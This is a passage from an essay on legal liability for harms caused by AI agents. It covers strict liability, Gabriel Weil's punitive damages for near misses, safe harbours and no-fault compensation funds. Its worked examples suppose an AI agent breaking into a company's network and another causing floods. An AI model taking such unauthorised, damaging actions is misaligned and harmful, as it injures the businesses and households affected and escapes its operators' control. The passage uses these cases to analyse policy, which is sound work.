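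Kahn also warns that strict liability might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. Suppose a software firm earns €10 million a year from an agent and pays €300,000 for the model inside it. If the model's supplier has to pay for €2 million of flood damage, it can charge the firm far more, stop supplying it, or launch its own agent and try to earn the €10 million itself. Dividing the liability according to each company's contribution would weaken the supplier's motive to compete with its customer. The Future of Life Institute's model bill does that, but its ban on shifting liability by contract leaves some of the motive in place.

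A company that controls both the model and the agent would at least see more of the failures and could fix them in training. But fewer companies would then build agents, and Weil and colleagues note that when many products depend on a few models, one failure can affect them all.

### Weil's proposal for near misses

Ordinary compensation gives developers little reason to prevent a disaster so large that they could never pay for it. In a 2024 paper on tort law and catastrophic AI risk, Gabriel Weil proposes charging them punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that they were risking such a disaster. These damages would cover the part of the possible disaster that the developers could not have paid for.

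Suppose an agent breaks into a company's network and causes €20,000 of damage. Experts conclude that a break-in of this kind has a 1 in 10,000 chance of shutting down a power grid, which would cost €10 billion. The developer and its insurers could pay at most €1 billion of that. This leaves €9 billion they could not pay, so the punitive damages are €9 billion ÷ 10,000, or €900,000.

| Expected cost of one break-in | Ordinary compensation | With Weil's punitive damages |
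|---|---|---|
| Damage to the company's network | €20,000 | €20,000 |
| Developer's share of a possible disaster | €100,000 | €100,000 |
| Charge for the unpayable part | €0 | €900,000 |
| Total | €120,000 | €1,020,000 |

If research costing €600,000 would prevent one such break-in a year, the developer has a reason to do it only under the figures in the second column. The method also works before any disaster has happened, which is its main advantage.

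Its weakness is that the punitive damages depend on an estimated probability. If another expert puts the chance at 1 in 100,000, the damages fall to €90,000 and the research costs the developer more than it saves. Courts have no track record to help them choose between the two estimates.

American law is another obstacle. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil would need them to drop that requirement. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and €900,000 in punitive damages would be 45 times the €20,000 in compensation. A more helpful precedent is *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Court upheld punitive damages 526 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. In Europe the proposal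 would need separate legislation, because the revised directive only provides for compensating victims.

People who think punishment requires blame will object to charging a careful developer €900,000. Calling the payment a risk charge and sending it to a public fund would partly answer that objection, since the company whose network was damaged lost only €20,000.

### Combining liability with a safe harbour

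A safe harbour could reward alignment research directly by excusing any developer that does it. The home-energy developer would pay €600,000 for the research and nothing for the remaining 40 floods. Even a developer with €1 million would do the research, which it wouldn't do under full liability. But 40 families a year would bear €800,000 of losses, and someone would have to decide which research earns the excuse. Although a regulator can require known tests, it can't easily require a developer to discover something nobody knows yet. A developer could also spend €600,000 on research chosen mainly because it was unlikely to find anything.

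Haykel suggests looking at combinations of liability, safe harbours and no-fault compensation. A compensation fund could pay the 40 families. If the home-energy agent had 100,000 users, a levy of €8 each would raise the €800,000. The United States has had a similar scheme for vaccines since 1988, funded by a tax on each dose of 75 cents per disease prevented. People injured by a vaccine can claim without proving fault.

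The vaccine scheme also shows how such a bargain can weaken the incentive to make products safer. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the law that created the scheme bars lawsuits over a vaccine's design. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that nobody would then ensure that manufacturers updated their designs as science advanced. A flat levy on AI agents would have the same fault, because a developer would pay €8 per user whether or not it did alignment work. Charging developers more when their agents cause more floods would restore some of the incentive.

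Another combination would still compensate every victim and use a safe harbour only to encourage honest reporting. Weil's punitive damages badly need something like this, because near misses are easy to hide when the victims don't notice them, as some victims of Anthropic's near misses didn't. In the power-grid example, reporting the break-in costs the developer €920,000. If it stays silent and has a 30% chance of getting caught, its expected cost is €276,000.

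Waiving the punitive damages for developers that report would solve that problem, but it would also remove the incentive to prevent the break-in. Quadrupling the punitive damages for concealment may work better. A developer that stayed silent would then pay an average of about €1.09 million (30% of €3.62 million), so it would do better to report and would still have a strong reason to do the research. Courts would have to distinguish concealment from honest oversights, such as Anthropic's failure to find its fourth incident in its first search.
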